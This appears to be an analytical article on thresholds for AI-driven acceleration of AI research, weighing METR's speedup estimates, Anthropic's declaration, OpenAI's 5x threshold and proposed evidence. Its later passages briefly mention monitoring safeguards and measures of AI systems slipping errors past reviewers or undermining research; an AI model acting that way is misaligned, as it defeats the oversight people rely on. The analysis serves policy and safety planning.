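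According to Zinner, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought its private estimate of just below two was more likely too high than too low. The data are not precise enough to settle whether METR's figure of 1.97x meets the threshold.

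The next statements came in the documents for Anthropic's public share offering, which must warn investors about risks. On 26 October the company wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. Eight days later it declared that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

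On 9 November, between these statements, Anthropic published the safety documentation for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. It also did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff. Zinner sees no contradiction with the declaration a day later, because that declaration was about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

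Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had found a doubling and thought AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing, so both conditions seemed to hold. The case is stronger because METR measured the doubling against a period when reasoning models had already raised the pace. Its main weakness is that the measured speedup falls to 1.4x when METR includes other developers' models.

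Anthropic's declaration is harder to assess than Cotra's argument because it depends on forecasts. The company has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. The material it removed from METR's assessment included its forecasts. Relying on forecasts gives the earliest possible warning, but outsiders cannot tell whether a forecast is well founded or a guess.

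### A low number or a high one

The best argument for a low threshold is that the safeguards it triggers take time to prepare. After meeting its threshold, Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees and by AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, regular tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports that outside experts review. If gains compound, a company that waits for certainty would have to build these safeguards while its models were improving several times as fast as before.

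The events of 2026 partly support this argument. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Anthropic estimated at least 1.5x when it released Opus 5.5 in late September, and METR's estimate was 1.9x by early November. A 1.5x threshold would have been reached about six weeks before Anthropic's declaration. But some of the rise came from adding unreleased models to the data, so the estimates do not show that the pace rose that quickly.

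A false alarm would also do fairly little harm under the present policy, because meeting the threshold does not by itself require Anthropic to stop or slow down. Better security and record-keeping would be useful even if the speedup faded. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a model this powerful, has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

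A low threshold is harder to justify if the response is expensive. If a company paused in response to what turned out to be faster chips or a new training method, the pause would cost it a great deal, and people would take its next warning less seriously. Low thresholds are also close to the noise in the data. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speedup ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analysed the scores, so the choice of statistical method could determine whether a 1.5x threshold was crossed.

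OpenAI's 5x threshold avoids nearly all of these problems. Even on the high estimate, the switch to GPUs would have averaged less than 2.5x in its first year. But in the example with a loop gain of 1.2, the current pace would reach 5x only after 14 months, about six months before the model's runaway point. Waiting for several months of sustained progress would use up much of that time.

A sensible compromise is to have lower thresholds trigger less demanding measures, a possibility Anthropic's policy already raises. At a 1.5x speedup, a developer could open its data to outside reviewers and start preparing. A decision to delay a model should depend on evidence about the feedback loop itself, because a higher speedup multiple is a poor substitute for that evidence.

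### Evidence that would make a low number informative

Records of what else changed would give better evidence of what caused a speedup. Chan and colleagues propose more than a dozen measures of AI research automation and argue that none is reliable on its own. They consider three relatively easy for companies to track: the number of researchers, how the company divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people. The compute figures would test Tadepalli's explanation. The spending figures would help with the budget check by Cunningham and colleagues if companies separated the cost of running AI researchers from the cost of their experiments.

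How long a speedup lasts is a good way to identify a one-time gain. In the growth model, a one-time gain big enough to double the overall pace of progress in its first year would raise it by an average of only about 1.1x in its second. If Anthropic's progress from October 2026 to October 2027 is still twice as fast as before, without an unusual rise in staff or compute, a single one-time gain would be a very implausible explanation. A few separate gains in a row could still produce the same result. If ideas get harder to find as slowly as the GATE model assumes by default, the effect of a one-time gain would also take several years to fade.

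But waiting a year uses up the time that a low threshold is meant to provide. In the example with a loop gain of 1.2, a company that waited another year after its yearly average passed 2x would get its answer after the model's runaway point. Checking whether a speedup persists is therefore better for withdrawing an alarm than for deciding whether to raise one.

The quickest evidence would be the extra uplift from each new model. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a loop can sustain itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by roughly 15%. In Greenblatt's model, with experiment compute fixed, that requires labour uplift to grow by a factor of

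$$1.15^{1/0.55} \approx 1.29$$

To keep the speedup from leveling off, a model that scores one point higher would have to make researchers about 29% faster than its predecessor did. If the gain per point rose from one model to the next, the feedback loop would be getting stronger, even if the total speedup was still below 1.5x. If the gain per point stayed well below 29%, a total speedup of 2x would probably level off.

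Companies could measure this by randomly assigning researchers to a new model or an older one, as METR did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6. METR's earlier type of trial was impractical because it required some people to work without AI, which this design avoids. The tasks would need to resemble whole research projects, including the choice of what to test, since a gain on coding alone overstates labour uplift. A difference of one ECI point is too small to measure reliably, so the comparison would work better with models several points apart.

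The public may never see much of this evidence, because companies consider it commercially sensitive. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. Industry totals would also help detect a loop that passes through several companies, each of which looks safe on its own. In the meantime, outside groups could estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources.

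Chan and colleagues would also track how well people can still supervise the research. Their measures include how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how many of its errors get past human reviewers, and attempts by AI systems to undermine the work. If AI made more of these decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work, a company would have reason to act whether its speedup was 1.2x or 5x.
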